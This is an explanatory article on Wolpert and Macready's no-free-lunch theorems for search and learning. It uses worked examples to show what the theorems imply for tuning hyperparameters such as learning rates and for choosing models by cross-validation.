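# The no-free-lunch theorems and the choice of hyperparameters

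## Hyperparameters, search and learning: the background

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about procedures that search for the best item in a collection or learn a general rule from examples. David Wolpert proved the best-known versions in the 1990s, working with William Macready on the ones about search. Roughly, all search procedures do equally well on average over every possible problem, and the same holds for all learning procedures. A procedure that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

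The theorems matter to people who train machine-learning systems because of hyperparameters, the settings someone has to choose before a learning method can run. Bad choices can ruin the result, and finding good ones takes time and computing power, so researchers and software makers would like values that work well on every task. How far the theorems rule out such values depends on the details, although at first they seem to rule them out completely. People who accept the mathematics still disagree about what practitioners should do.

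### A learning method and its settings

A learning method takes labelled examples, the training data, and produces a rule for labelling new cases. A small neural network for reading handwritten digits, for example, is a formula with several thousand adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. The method runs a batch of images through the formula, measures how wrong the answers are, and works out how the error would change if each weight grew slightly. It then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error, by an amount proportional to that rate of change, and repeats the process with the next batch. The constant of proportionality is the learning rate. If it is tiny, the weights will have barely changed by the end of training, and if it is huge, each correction overshoots and the error may never settle.

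The learning rate is a hyperparameter. Hyperparameters are an input to the learning method, while the weights are an output (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021, *Hyperparameter Optimization*). The number of layers in the network is another hyperparameter, as is the depth of a tree in methods that build decision trees. A *setting* assigns a value to every hyperparameter of a method. In the digit example only the learning rate varies, so a setting is simply a learning rate. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, call the learning rate perhaps the most important hyperparameter in most popular training algorithms.

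To choose a learning rate, a practitioner with 10,000 labelled images might train the network on 8,000 of them, once for each candidate rate, and then check each trained network on the 2,000 held back. The share of held-back images that the network labels correctly is the validation score of that setting. Suppose, with invented figures, that the scores come out like this:

| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
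|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation score | 62% | 91% | 96% | 94% | 10% |

The practitioner keeps 0.01. At a rate of 1 the network does no better than guessing among ten digits.

Scoring on held-back images is essential. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hyperparameter that sets a penalty on large weights, to keep the learned rule simple. Choosing the penalty by minimising the training objective would select the smallest one available, whatever the data, and so defeat the hyperparameter's purpose. When data are scarce, practitioners often use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, train five times with a different part held out each time, and average the five scores.

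Choosing hyperparameters carefully can bring large gains. Franceschi and colleagues describe an experiment in classifying product reviews as positive or negative. Logistic regression, a much simpler method than a neural network, reached 91.56 per cent accuracy with seven tuned hyperparameters, while the best neural network in the comparison reached 92.22 per cent. For AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, automatic tuning raised its win rate against a copy with a fixed baseline setting from 50 to 66.5 per cent.

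### Defaults and tuners

Many users never choose hyperparameter values themselves. Popular software libraries such as scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM come with *defaults*, the values used when nobody tunes them for the problem at hand. *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) studies these values. Whoever picks a default is betting that it will work tolerably well on problems they have never seen.

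Kasimbeg and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case of reusing hyperparameters, in which someone tunes them once on a small task, such as digit recognition, and then uses the same values to train a large translation model. If this worked across radically different tasks, they argue, the training method might as well have no hyperparameters. They consider the number of hyperparameters less important than how much the best values change from one task to the next. They define a hyperparameter-free method as one that works well on a variety of tasks without any task-specific choice by the user, and they knew of no such method in wide use in deep learning in 2025.

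The alternative to a default is a *tuner*, a procedure that tries settings one after another and keeps the best. Bischl and colleagues describe a loop that established tuners share. The tuner proposes a setting, trains the method with it, computes the validation score, adds both to a record, and repeats until the budget runs out. Grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced values. Random search draws values at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the record so far, then uses it to pick a setting that looks promising or one whose score is very uncertain. The table above is the record of a grid search with a single hyperparameter.

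Automated tuning still requires human judgement. Someone has to choose the range of values to search, such as learning rates between 0.0001 and 1, and Kasimbeg and colleagues point out that Bayesian optimisation and similar techniques offer no guidance on this choice. Tuners also have their own hyperparameters. *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) lists several, including the form of the statistical model and the rule for picking the next setting.

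### Where the theorems apply

A no-free-lunch theorem applies to the digit network at two levels, and it helps to keep them apart.

If the learning rate is fixed at 0.01 and everything else about a network's training is fixed too, the training procedure is a single learning algorithm that turns any set of training data into a rule for labelling images. Changing the rate to 0.1 gives a different learning algorithm, since the same data would lead to different weights. The no-free-lunch theorem for learning concerns the error of such algorithms on inputs that were not in the training data, averaged over all possible ways of assigning labels to inputs.

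Predicting labels for unseen inputs is difficult because logic alone never settles them. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) use the old example that the Sun having risen every day so far does not logically imply that it will rise tomorrow. They also describe a hidden function that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18, returns numbers in the same range, and sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0, but a cubic formula, in arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as a clock does at 12, fits the three observations equally well and sends 0 to 9. A learning method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Hyperparameters shape this bias, as Franceschi and colleagues note in their definition of hyperparameters, so choosing a setting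 partly means choosing a bias.

The tuner works one level above the network, with settings and scores instead of images and labels. The *objective function* is the rule that gives each point of a search space its score. In the example, the search space is the five learning rates, and the objective function is the row of scores in the table. *Black-box search* is search that learns about the objective function only from the scores of the points it has tried. Tuning is usually black-box search, because nobody has a usable formula for computing a validation score from a learning rate. Scoring a single setting can also take a long time. Franceschi and colleagues estimate that training ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on a common collection of small pictures takes more than two hours on one type of rented cloud machine.

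The no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation is about black-box search, and a "problem" in it is an objective function. A new collection of images or a change to the network's design can therefore give the tuner a new problem, with a new set of scores for the hyperparameter settings.

Averaging over problems requires deciding how much each one counts. A *prior over problems* sets these weights by giving the probability of meeting each possible problem. The basic theorems weight every problem equally. A tuner's prior might instead express a belief that neighbouring learning rates tend to have similar scores, or that rates above 1 almost always fail. Wolpert and Macready (1997) showed in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that how well a search method performs depends on how closely it matches the prior its problems come from.

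Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a scientist who uses cross-validation to choose from a fixed list of favourite learning algorithms, then trains the winner on all the data. The whole routine is a fixed procedure that turns training data into predictions, so it is itself a learning algorithm. The digit network and its tuner together are a learning algorithm for the same reason. The theorem for optimisation applies to the search for a high validation score. The theorem for learning applies to the tuner, network and validation images together when we ask how well the final network will do on images that are not in any of the data.

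### From Hume to Wolpert and Macready

The worry behind the theorems goes back at least to David Hume, who argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that even after we have often observed two things together, "we have no reason to draw any inference" about things beyond our experience. Martin Sewell's web page *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the idea from Hume to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that learning without bias is futile, and then to the results of the 1990s.

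Wolpert's first versions of the no-free-lunch theorems date from 1992, according to *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021). One of Wolpert's early papers, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, proved that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify a link between a good fit to the training data and a low error elsewhere. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) drew on Wolpert's work and called the idea a conservation law, a term from physics. By this law, any better-than-chance performance in some learning situations comes with an equal amount of worse-than-chance performance in others. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) stated the results for learning in the form that later writers usually cite, and credited the phrase "no free lunch" to the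 computer scientist David Haussler.

Wolpert and Macready (1995) set out the theorem for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, a Santa Fe Institute working paper. They explained the name there by saying that a search algorithm performs only as well as the knowledge about the objective function put into it, so good performance is never free. In their 1997 journal paper, they targeted the general-purpose search methods then in fashion, which users applied to wide classes of problems with little or no adjustment. These included evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection, and simulated annealing, which borrows from statistical physics. By Wolpert's count, the 1997 paper had over 10,000 citations by the summer of 2020.

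### Can one setting be good everywhere?

Wolpert and Macready concluded from their theorem that tests of an algorithm "with a particular parameter setting" on a few sample problems are of limited use, and warned that one should be very wary of extending the results to other problems. Recommended hyperparameter settings commonly rest on such tests. This raises the question of whether one setting can be good on every problem and, if not, what justifies choosing one setting over another.

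Wolpert and Macready argue that only knowledge of the problems at hand can justify a choice of algorithm, and that someone has to build this knowledge into the method. In their view, the fact that real problems have some structure is not, alone, a reason to prefer any particular algorithm.

Others reply that the problems people meet in practice share enough structure for the theorems to be set aside. Rao and colleagues gave an early form of this answer in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995). They accepted Schaffer's law as true but thought its way of adding up performance was relevant "only in a uniformly random universe".

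A more recent answer is to learn the missing assumptions from earlier tasks. *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* treats past and future tasks as draws from the same unknown distribution, and uses the past tasks to find a hyperparameter setting with a provable guarantee on future ones.

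## The theorem for optimisation, worked through on three settings

Suppose someone tuning the digit network has only three learning rates to choose from: a, b and c, in increasing order. A rate scores 1 if it produces a usable network and 0 otherwise. Each possible objective function can be written as a string of three digits, so 011 means that a fails while b and c work. There are eight such strings, from 000 to 111. If all eight functions count equally and there is time for only two training runs, it makes no difference which two rates the tuner tries. Wolpert and Macready's theorem extends this result to any finite number of settings and scores.

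### The statement and its assumptions

Let X be the search space, here the three rates, and Y the set of possible scores, here 0 and 1. If X has n points and Y has k scores, there are kⁿ possible objective functions f, which is 2³ = 8 in the example. A search method is a rule that takes the points tried so far, with their scores, and picks the next point. Let A and B be two search methods, m the number of points each may try, and d one particular trace, such as the scores 0, 1 in that order. P(d | f, m, A) is the probability that A produces the trace d when it tries m points on the function f. Theorem 1 of Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper is the equation

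Σ_f P(d | f, m, A) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, B)

where Σ_f means the sum over all kⁿ functions. It holds for every choice of A, B, m and d. If a method involves no chance, each probability is 0 or 1, and the sum simply counts the functions on which the method produces d.

Users care less about traces than about performance, such as the best score found or the number of trials needed to find it. But if a performance measure depends only on the trace, A and B reach each level of performance on equally many functions. Their performance therefore has the same average and, as Christian Igel points out in his review chapter *No Free Lunch Theorems* (not Sewell's web page of the same title), the same variance. Averaged over all functions, hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring point it can find, is therefore no better at finding a maximum than a method that always moves to the worst neighbour.

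The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- X and Y are finite. Any search on a digital computer meets this condition, because the machine stores each number in a fixed number of bits, typically 32 or 64.
- The method never tries the same point twice. Many real methods do, and Wolpert and Macready deal with them by counting only distinct trials. A look-up table of past scores has the same effect, at the price of some memory.
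- Performance depends on the trace alone. Running time does not count, nor does the work of deciding where to look next. Igel finds this reasonable for most applications, since scoring a point usually takes far longer than choosing it.
- The search is black-box. This excludes branch and bound, a technique that discards whole groups of solutions after examining partial ones. A tuner that abandons a training run halfway because the error looks bad falls outside the theorem for a similar reason.
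- The function stays the same during the search, and every function has equal weight in the sum.

The result for deterministic methods also covers random ones. A random method could make all its random draws before the search begins and then follow a fixed rule. Using it therefore amounts to picking a deterministic method at random, and since all deterministic methods have the same average performance, the random method has that average too.

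### Why the two sums are equal

The shortest proof, given in Toussaint's lecture slides *No Free Lunch* (2024), treats the unknown function f as random, with all kⁿ functions equally likely. This is the same as rolling a fair k-sided die once for every point of X and using the result as that point's score. The rolls are independent, so the scores at some points carry no information about the score at any other point.

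A count confirms this. Ebtekar and colleagues state it for learning, but it applies to any functions between finite sets. After a method has tried t points, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵗ functions agree with the scores seen so far, and at any untried point each of the k possible scores occurs in exactly kⁿ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ of them. The next score is therefore equally likely to be any of the k values, whatever the earlier scores were and whichever untried point the method picks, so no rule for picking points can help. Multiplying the probabilities over m trials gives every trace a probability of 1/kᵐ under every method, so both sides of the equation equal kⁿ⁻ᵐ.

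Wolpert and Macready's proof is longer and uses induction on the number of trials. Toussaint considers their proof "overly complicated" and the theorem almost trivial, and thinks the hard part is interpreting it.

In the example k is 2, n is 3 and m is 2, so each of the traces 00, 01, 10 and 11 occurs on exactly two of the eight functions. A tuner fails to find a working rate only when it gets the trace 00. It therefore succeeds on six functions out of eight, whichever two rates it tries:

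| Scores of a, b, c | Try a, then b | Try a, then c |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | fails | fails |
| 001 | fails | succeeds |
| 010 | succeeds | fails |
| 011 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 100 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 101 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 110 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 111 | succeeds | succeeds |
| Total | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

A tuner that chooses its next setting based on earlier results does no better. If it tries b first and moves to a after a failure or to c after a success, it fails on 000 and 001 and succeeds on the other six.

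Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, checked a slightly larger case by computer, running all 24 fixed orders of trying four points on all 16 functions that give each point a 0 or a 1. The results fitted the theorem. Sroka then built new collections of functions by adding and subtracting the original ones, and on these some orders did consistently better than others.

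### Leaving out two of the functions

The same thing happens with three learning rates once some functions are excluded. Suppose the user believes that the middle rate always gives the same result as at least one of its neighbours. This belief, a weak form of the idea that similar rates give similar results, rules out 010, where only the middle rate works, and 101, where only the middle rate fails.

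On the six functions that remain, trying a and then c finds a working rate on five, while trying a and then b finds one on four. Rate a fails on 000, 001 and 011. Of these three functions, b works on one and c on two, so after a fails the tuner should skip its neighbour b and try c, at the far end. Among the original eight functions, a failed on four, and b and c each worked on two of those, so a failure at a gave no reason to prefer either.

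The theorem still holds for the full set. On the two functions left out, trying a and then c succeeds once, and trying a and then b succeeds twice. This cancels the first order's one extra success on the other six, so both orders succeed on six of the eight functions. If the user's belief is wrong and the true function is 010, a tuner that relies on that belief and tries a and then c fails.

### Performance as a match between method and prior

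The user's belief is a prior over problems that gives 010 and 101 a probability of zero and the other functions one sixth each. Wolpert gives a formula for the performance of any method under any prior. Let φ be an outcome, such as finding a working rate within two trials. Then

P(φ | A, m) = Σ_f P(f) × D(f)

where P(f) is the prior probability of f, and D(f) is the probability that method A achieves φ on f within m trials. The numbers D(f) depend on the method and have nothing to do with which problems are likely. For P(f) it is the other way round.

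A sum of products like this is an inner product of two lists. With the functions in order from 000 to 111, the list D is (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for trying a and then c, and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for trying a and then b. The uniform prior gives each function probability 1/8, so both methods succeed with probability 6/8. The user's prior is (1/6, 1/6, 0, 1/6, 1/6, 0, 1/6, 1/6), so the first method succeeds with probability 5/6 and the second with probability 4/6.

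Wolpert and Macready interpret the formula geometrically. Each list is an arrow in a space with one dimension per function, eight in this case. The uniform prior points along the diagonal, with equal components in all eight dimensions. By the theorem, every deterministic two-trial method has a list with exactly six 1s, so all the arrows have the same length and lie on a cone around the diagonal, at an angle of 30 degrees to it. A prior that points away from the diagonal may lie closer to some arrows than to others, and the methods with the closest arrows then perform best. But some priors away from the diagonal are equally close to all the arrows, so the methods still tie.

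If the prior is known, one can in principle compute the best method. Igel's chapter shows how to do this by planning backwards from the last trial, though the calculation is usually far too large for real search spaces. It is easy for three rates. Under the user's prior, a two-trial method can achieve at most 5/6, which it does by trying the two ends.

A user may know only that the prior is not uniform. Wolpert covers this case by averaging over all possible priors. By symmetry, every function is equally probable under this average, so all methods tie again, as they do under a uniform prior. If one method beats another under some priors, it must lose by as much in total under the rest.

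### The exact condition for a tie

A uniform prior over all functions is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that all search methods that never repeat a point perform equally over a set of equally likely functions, on every measure based on the trace, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Later writers call this result the sharpened theorem.

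The set {001, 010, 100}, in which exactly one rate works, is closed under permutation because moving the single 1 to another rate always gives a function in the set. The user's six functions are not closed, because swapping the scores of b and c turns 001 into 010, which is not among them.

Scores in a closed set need not be independent. On {001, 010, 100}, a failure at a raises the probability that b works from 1/3 to 1/2, but it does the same for c, so the tuner still has no reason to prefer either. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains that, in general, even when the number of untried points with each score is known, every arrangement of those scores over the points remains equally likely, so there is still no information about where the good points are.

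Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give the average number of trials any method needs to find one of g good points among n as (n + 1)/(g + 1), when the good points are equally likely to lie anywhere. With one working rate out of three, the average is two trials. With four good settings out of 100, it is about 20 for grid search, random search and Bayesian optimisation alike.

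Two functions belong to the same class if they have the same scores, rearranged among the settings. A set of functions is closed if it contains only whole classes. The three learning rates give four classes, one for each number of working rates from zero to three. These classes combine into 15 non-empty closed sets, out of 255 non-empty sets of functions. The theorem does not establish whether the problems people meet in practice ever form a closed set.

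Igel and Toussaint's main result drops the requirement that all functions in the set be equally likely. All methods tie under a prior if and only if functions in the same class have the same probability, which may differ between classes. For example, suppose 000 has probability 0.1, each function with one working rate has 0.2, each function with two working rates has 0.1, and 111 has zero. This prior is far from uniform, yet any two trials find a working rate with probability 0.7.

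Their proof that the condition is necessary also works on three rates. Under the user's prior, 001 has probability 1/6 and 010 has probability zero, although they belong to the same class. Suppose one method tries the rates in the order a, b, c and another in the order a, c, b. The first gets the trace 0, 0, 1 only on 001, and the second gets it only on 010. A performance measure that gives this trace one point and every other trace zero therefore averages 1/6 for the first method and zero for the second. Nobody would use such a measure. When the condition fails, some pair of methods differs in average performance on some measure, but the user may not care about that measure or be considering those methods.

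Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions*, independently reached the same condition and applied it to simplicity. Methods no longer all tie if the functions have sufficiently short descriptions, or if the prior makes functions with shorter descriptions more likely. Suppose that only the lowest forty of a hundred learning rates work. That sentence describes the function completely. If the forty working rates are scattered instead, a description usually has to list them. The two functions are in the same class, but a prior that favours short descriptions gives them different probabilities.

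Particular methods can tie on sets that are not closed. Trying a then b succeeds on 010 and fails on 001, while trying a then c does the reverse, so these two methods tie on the set {001, 010}. Trying b then c beats both there. Whitley and Rowe's focused theorem is about sets like this, which depend on the methods being compared. Joyce and Herrmann's restricted-metric theorem also fixes the performance measure, which can make the sets smaller still. If only the best score counts, trying a then b ties with trying b then a on the single function 011. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, reviews these refinements and finds that they add little in practice. The refinements guarantee that a method that beats random search on some functions loses to it on others, which the sharpened theorem already guaranteed.

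### Continuous search spaces

In principle a learning rate can be any positive number, but the theorem assumes a finite search space. Mathematicians disagree about whether the theorem holds without that assumption.

Auger and Teytaud argued in 2008 that the theorem does not extend to continuous spaces. According to Toussaint's summary, the short proof requires the scores at any two different points to be independent, however close together the points are. Auger and Teytaud hold that no legitimate probability distribution over functions on a continuous space has this property.

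Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009), in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, accept this conclusion for the theorem as Wolpert and Macready stated it, but they blame the use of probability and rebuild the theory using only sets and permutations. Roughly, for any two search methods and any function, there is another function on which the second method gets the same scores, in the same order, as the first method gets on the original. This symmetry also holds for infinite spaces, under some technical conditions, but it does not give an average over all functions, which is what most people mean by the theorem.

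*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) narrows the gap between the two positions. It proves that priors under which all methods perform equally well do exist on continuous spaces. But if the random function must also be measurable, a standard technical condition in probability theory, only trivial cases remain, in which either the problem is essentially discrete or the function is constant. Some later work treats the question as closed. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), for example, states flatly that the theorem does not apply to continuous optimisation.

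For tuning, it matters little whether the theorem holds on continuous spaces. A computer can represent only finitely many learning rates, so the finite theorem covers them. If the theorem does fail on continuous spaces, this only means that some methods do better than others under each acceptable prior, and a user would still need to know which prior applies. Toussaint makes the related point that if scores at points that are not close together give no information about each other, no method that keeps away from points it has already tried can search intelligently.

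### Known exceptions

Some exceptions arise even in finite spaces, when one of the other assumptions fails or when the comparison involves more than averages.

The simplest case is a tuner that repeats a trial. If it spends both trials on rate a, it succeeds on four of the eight functions instead of six. Random search that may draw the same rate twice succeeds with probability 2/3 instead of 3/4. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that methods which revisit points break the closure condition that the sharpened theorem needs. Repeating a trial can still add information, because two training runs with the same learning rate can start from different random weights and end with different scores.

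*Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, a later paper by Wolpert and Macready, gives the multi-armed bandit problem as an example where the theorem need not apply. In this problem, each option pays out a random amount and the player may choose the same option again.

Another exception is that two methods with the same average can differ in the size of their wins and losses on individual functions, as an example in Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper shows. Suppose the three rates, a, b and c, can each score 1, 2 or 3. Method A starts at a, then moves to b if it finds a 1 or a 2, and to c if it finds a 3. Method B starts at b, then moves to a if it finds a 1, and to c if it finds a 2. When a, b and c score 1, 2 and 3, A finds the scores 1 and 2 while B finds 2 and 3. No function gives the reverse result, in which A finds 2 and 3 while B finds 1 and 2.

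If finding 2 and 3 scores two points, finding 1 and 2 scores none, and anything else scores one, then B beats A by two points on one function, while A never beats B by more than one. The averages are equal, so A must have more one-point wins than B. A user who mainly wants to avoid losing by a wide margin would therefore have a reason to prefer B without knowing anything about the prior. Nobody knew in 1997 how common such differences are, and in 2020 Wolpert still listed them as a subject for future research.

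*Coevolutionary Free Lunches* is mainly about self-play, in which players train against each other to produce a champion for a later contest. The champion's quality is its payoff against the opponent's strongest reply, which training may never have tested. Performance therefore depends on the function as well as on the trace, and some methods do better than others on average over all functions.

The paper's smallest example has two moves, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of 1/2 or 1. Suppose training has tested one reply to each move, with a payoff of 1/2 for the first move and 1 for the second. The first move's worst payoff is then certain to be 1/2. The second move's worst payoff is 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, depending on the untested reply, so it averages 3/4. Assuming only the uniform prior, a champion that picks the second move does better on average than one that picks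 the first.

The same reasoning applies when a learning rate has to work on several datasets and is judged by its worst score. Each trial tests one rate on one dataset. Once a rate has failed on one dataset, further tests of it are pointless, so a tuner that skips them does better on average over all possible tables of scores.

A final exception can arise when tuning has several goals, such as high accuracy and short training time. Igel notes that the theorem extends to several objectives, which covers measures that rate each method by its own trace. But there is often no single best result, and people may instead compare two methods' results directly, for instance by counting how often one beats the other on every goal. Such a measure depends on two traces at once, so Theorem 1 does not cover it. This can matter even with one goal, as the head-to-head example shows. A measure that gave B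 a point whenever B found 2 and 3 while A found 1 and 2, and gave A a point for the reverse, would favour B on average over all functions.

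## The theorem for learning and what it says about validation

A tuner picks a learning rate for the digit network to get a high validation score, but the user wants a network that classifies new images correctly. Wolpert and Schaffer's theorem for learning concerns whether a high validation score gives any reason to expect that.

A learner tries to guess the *target function*, which assigns the true label to each input, from examples. Its *off-training-set error* is the fraction of inputs outside the training data that it labels incorrectly. In the simplest case, there are two possible labels and finitely many inputs, at least one of which is not in the training data. By the theorem, every learning algorithm then has an off-training-set error of exactly 1/2, averaged over all target functions with equal weight.

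### Eight kinds of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 target functions. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds, found none of them tasty, and must now predict the other two. Four of the 256 target functions agree with what it has seen, one for each way of labelling the last two kinds:

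| True labels of the two untried kinds | Error if the learner guesses "not tasty" for both | Error if it guesses "not tasty", then "tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| not tasty, not tasty | 0 | 1/2 |
| not tasty, tasty | 1/2 | 0 |
| tasty, not tasty | 1/2 | 1 |
| tasty, tasty | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The other two guesses give the same four errors in a different order. The average also doesn't depend on the six known labels being the same. There are 64 ways to label those six kinds, and each leaves the same four possibilities for the other two, so the average error over all 256 target functions is also 1/2. A learner that extends the pattern in its data does no better on average than one that ignores the data or predicts the opposite.

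As in the theorem for optimisation, equal weights mean that the known labels carry no information about the others. The average error rises with the number of possible labels. For ten digits it is 90 per cent, the same as for random guessing.

The original theorem also covers partly random labels, so the same kind of bowl may be tasty one day and not the next. Each input has its own probability of being tasty, and the theorem averages uniformly over all values of that probability from 0 to 1. The inputs may occur with any frequencies.

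### Why only unseen inputs count

If the six known kinds counted as well, a learner could beat the average just by memorising their labels. Suppose all eight kinds are equally common. A learner that repeats the six labels it knows and guesses the rest has an average error of 1/8, while one that reverses the six known labels has an average error of 7/8. Wolpert leaves out the known inputs because the ability to reproduce the training data is usually not of interest and could make the results misleading. He compares this with the rule in the theorem for optimisation that a search method never tries the same point twice.

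Most of learning theory measures error over all inputs, including those in the training data. Wolpert's measure leaves the training inputs out. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this is clearly better when labels are partly random, because someone who has tried a kind of bowl once still does not know how often it is tasty.

For large problems, the choice of measure often matters little. If inputs consist of k yes-or-no features and all combinations are equally common, the two expected errors differ by at most n/2ᵏ after n training examples. With 40 features and fewer than a million examples, the difference is less than one in a million. Real inputs are not spread so evenly, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that the two measures are often still very close.

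### Squared error and other losses

So far every mistake has counted the same, which is called zero-one loss, but some tasks call for a different measure. Suppose the learner has to predict a rating from 1 to 5, and its loss is the square of the difference between its guess and the true rating. If all five ratings are equally likely, a guess of 3 has an average loss of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2, and a guess of 1 has an average loss of (0 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 16)/5 = 6. A learner that always guesses 3 is therefore better, averaged over all target functions, than one that always guesses 1. All algorithms tie only if the loss function gives every guess the same average loss.

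Wolpert (1995) pointed out this exception in a working paper, and *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, a companion to the main 1996 paper, covers such cases. The exception is small because, as the working paper also shows, any algorithm does only as well on average as a "randomized" version of itself, even under squared error. Roughly, shuffling which training data lead to which guesses doesn't change the average error. In the rating example, a guess of 3 has an average squared error of 2 whatever the training data were, so the advantage comes entirely from guessing near the middle, not from learning.

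### Worst-case theorems

A widely used textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning* by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), gives the name "no free lunch" to a different theorem. Under this theorem, every learner fails on some task on which another learner succeeds. The theorem involves no average over tasks and no prior.

*No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the exact statement. For any learning algorithm and any training set size below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution over labelled inputs on which the algorithm's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Some rule predicts the labels in that same distribution without error. The algorithm's error counts all inputs, including those in the training data.

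We can follow the proof using the oatmeal example. Suppose the learner has three training examples, and only six of the eight kinds of bowl ever turn up, each equally often.

1. The three examples leave at least three of the six kinds unseen.
2. There are 64 ways to label the six kinds. For any unseen kind, these fall into pairs that differ only in the label of that kind. The learner gets the same data under both members of a pair, makes the same guess, and is wrong under exactly one. Its average error on each unseen kind is therefore 1/2.
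3. Unseen kinds make up at least half of the six, so the average error over all six is at least 1/4.
4. At least one of the 64 labellings must be as bad for the learner as the average, so its expected error there is 1/4 or more. Since an error cannot exceed 1, it must be above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The proof uses the same uniform average as Wolpert's theorem, but only to show that a bad labelling exists, so nobody can dismiss the result by rejecting the uniform prior. But the result is weaker than Wolpert's. The bad task may never come up in practice, and the theorem does not imply that any two learners tie. The learner that succeeds on the bad task may also be a trivial one that ignores its data and always gives the labels that happen to be right.

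Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, present both kinds of result. Their worst-case version is stronger than the textbook's. For any classifier and any fixed number of examples, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors but the classifier's expected error is arbitrarily close to 1/2.

The worst-case theorem is compatible with a known result about nearest-neighbour methods, which label a new input by a vote among the most similar training examples. With suitable choices, their error approaches the lowest possible value on every distribution as the data grow. That result describes the limit, whereas the theorem fixes the number of examples first, so the distribution on which the method does badly can differ at each sample size.

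Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls results like Wolpert's "measure-relative" because they hold only under some ways of weighting the possible situations. Belot calls results like the textbook's "absolute", and proves such results for learners that see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and have to predict each next digit. In the simplest version, a learner succeeds on a sequence if its predictions are all correct from some point on. Every learner succeeds on a countable set of sequences and fails on an uncountable set, which is a larger infinity.

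Some of these are what Belot calls "evil twin" results, which show that for each method there is another that succeeds only where the first fails. In the simplest version, the twin always predicts the opposite of the first method.

In the other kind of result, "better-but-no-best", every method has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and in some others. The idea goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction machine T, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what T predicts, so T is always wrong. A second machine can predict this sequence for as long as the data match it, and copy T after the first mismatch. It succeeds on everything T does and on one more sequence. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, such results go against the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, since some methods are strictly better than others. The second machine can be strictly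 better than T because success depends only on the long run, so its mistakes before the switch don't count.

### Cross-validation and its opposite

Wolpert's averaged theorem has an awkward consequence for tuning. To show this, Wolpert gives his imaginary scientist, who uses cross-validation to choose from a fixed list of learning algorithms, a rival with the same list. For the digit network, the list could be the five learning rates, with everything else about training held constant.

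1. The first scientist picks the learning rate with the best cross-validation score.
2. The second scientist picks the rate with the worst score. Wolpert calls this anti-cross-validation.
3. Because the list is fixed, both routines are themselves learning algorithms.
4. The theorem applies to all learning algorithms. Averaged over all target functions, the two scientists have the same off-training-set error.

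The theorem still applies when images are held back for validation, because the choice of learning rate depends on those images, so off-training-set error excludes them.

In the oatmeal example, a crude method could give every bowl the same label, with the choice of label as its only hyperparameter. If five of the six known kinds are not tasty and one is, the setting "not tasty" scores 5/6 and "tasty" scores 1/6. Cross-validation therefore picks "not tasty", and anti-cross-validation picks "tasty". If both untried kinds are not tasty, cross-validation makes no mistakes and anti-cross-validation makes two. If both are tasty, these results are reversed. In the two cases where only one is tasty, each method makes one mistake.

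Wolpert does not recommend picking the worst score, and he concedes that it is hard to construct actual target functions on which anti-cross-validation wins, or to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He concludes that everyone who trusts cross-validation relies on some prior over problems that favours it. Researchers argue about other priors, such as a preference for smooth functions, but nobody debates this one or has managed to write it down. Contests that rank learning algorithms on hidden test data also depend on this prior.

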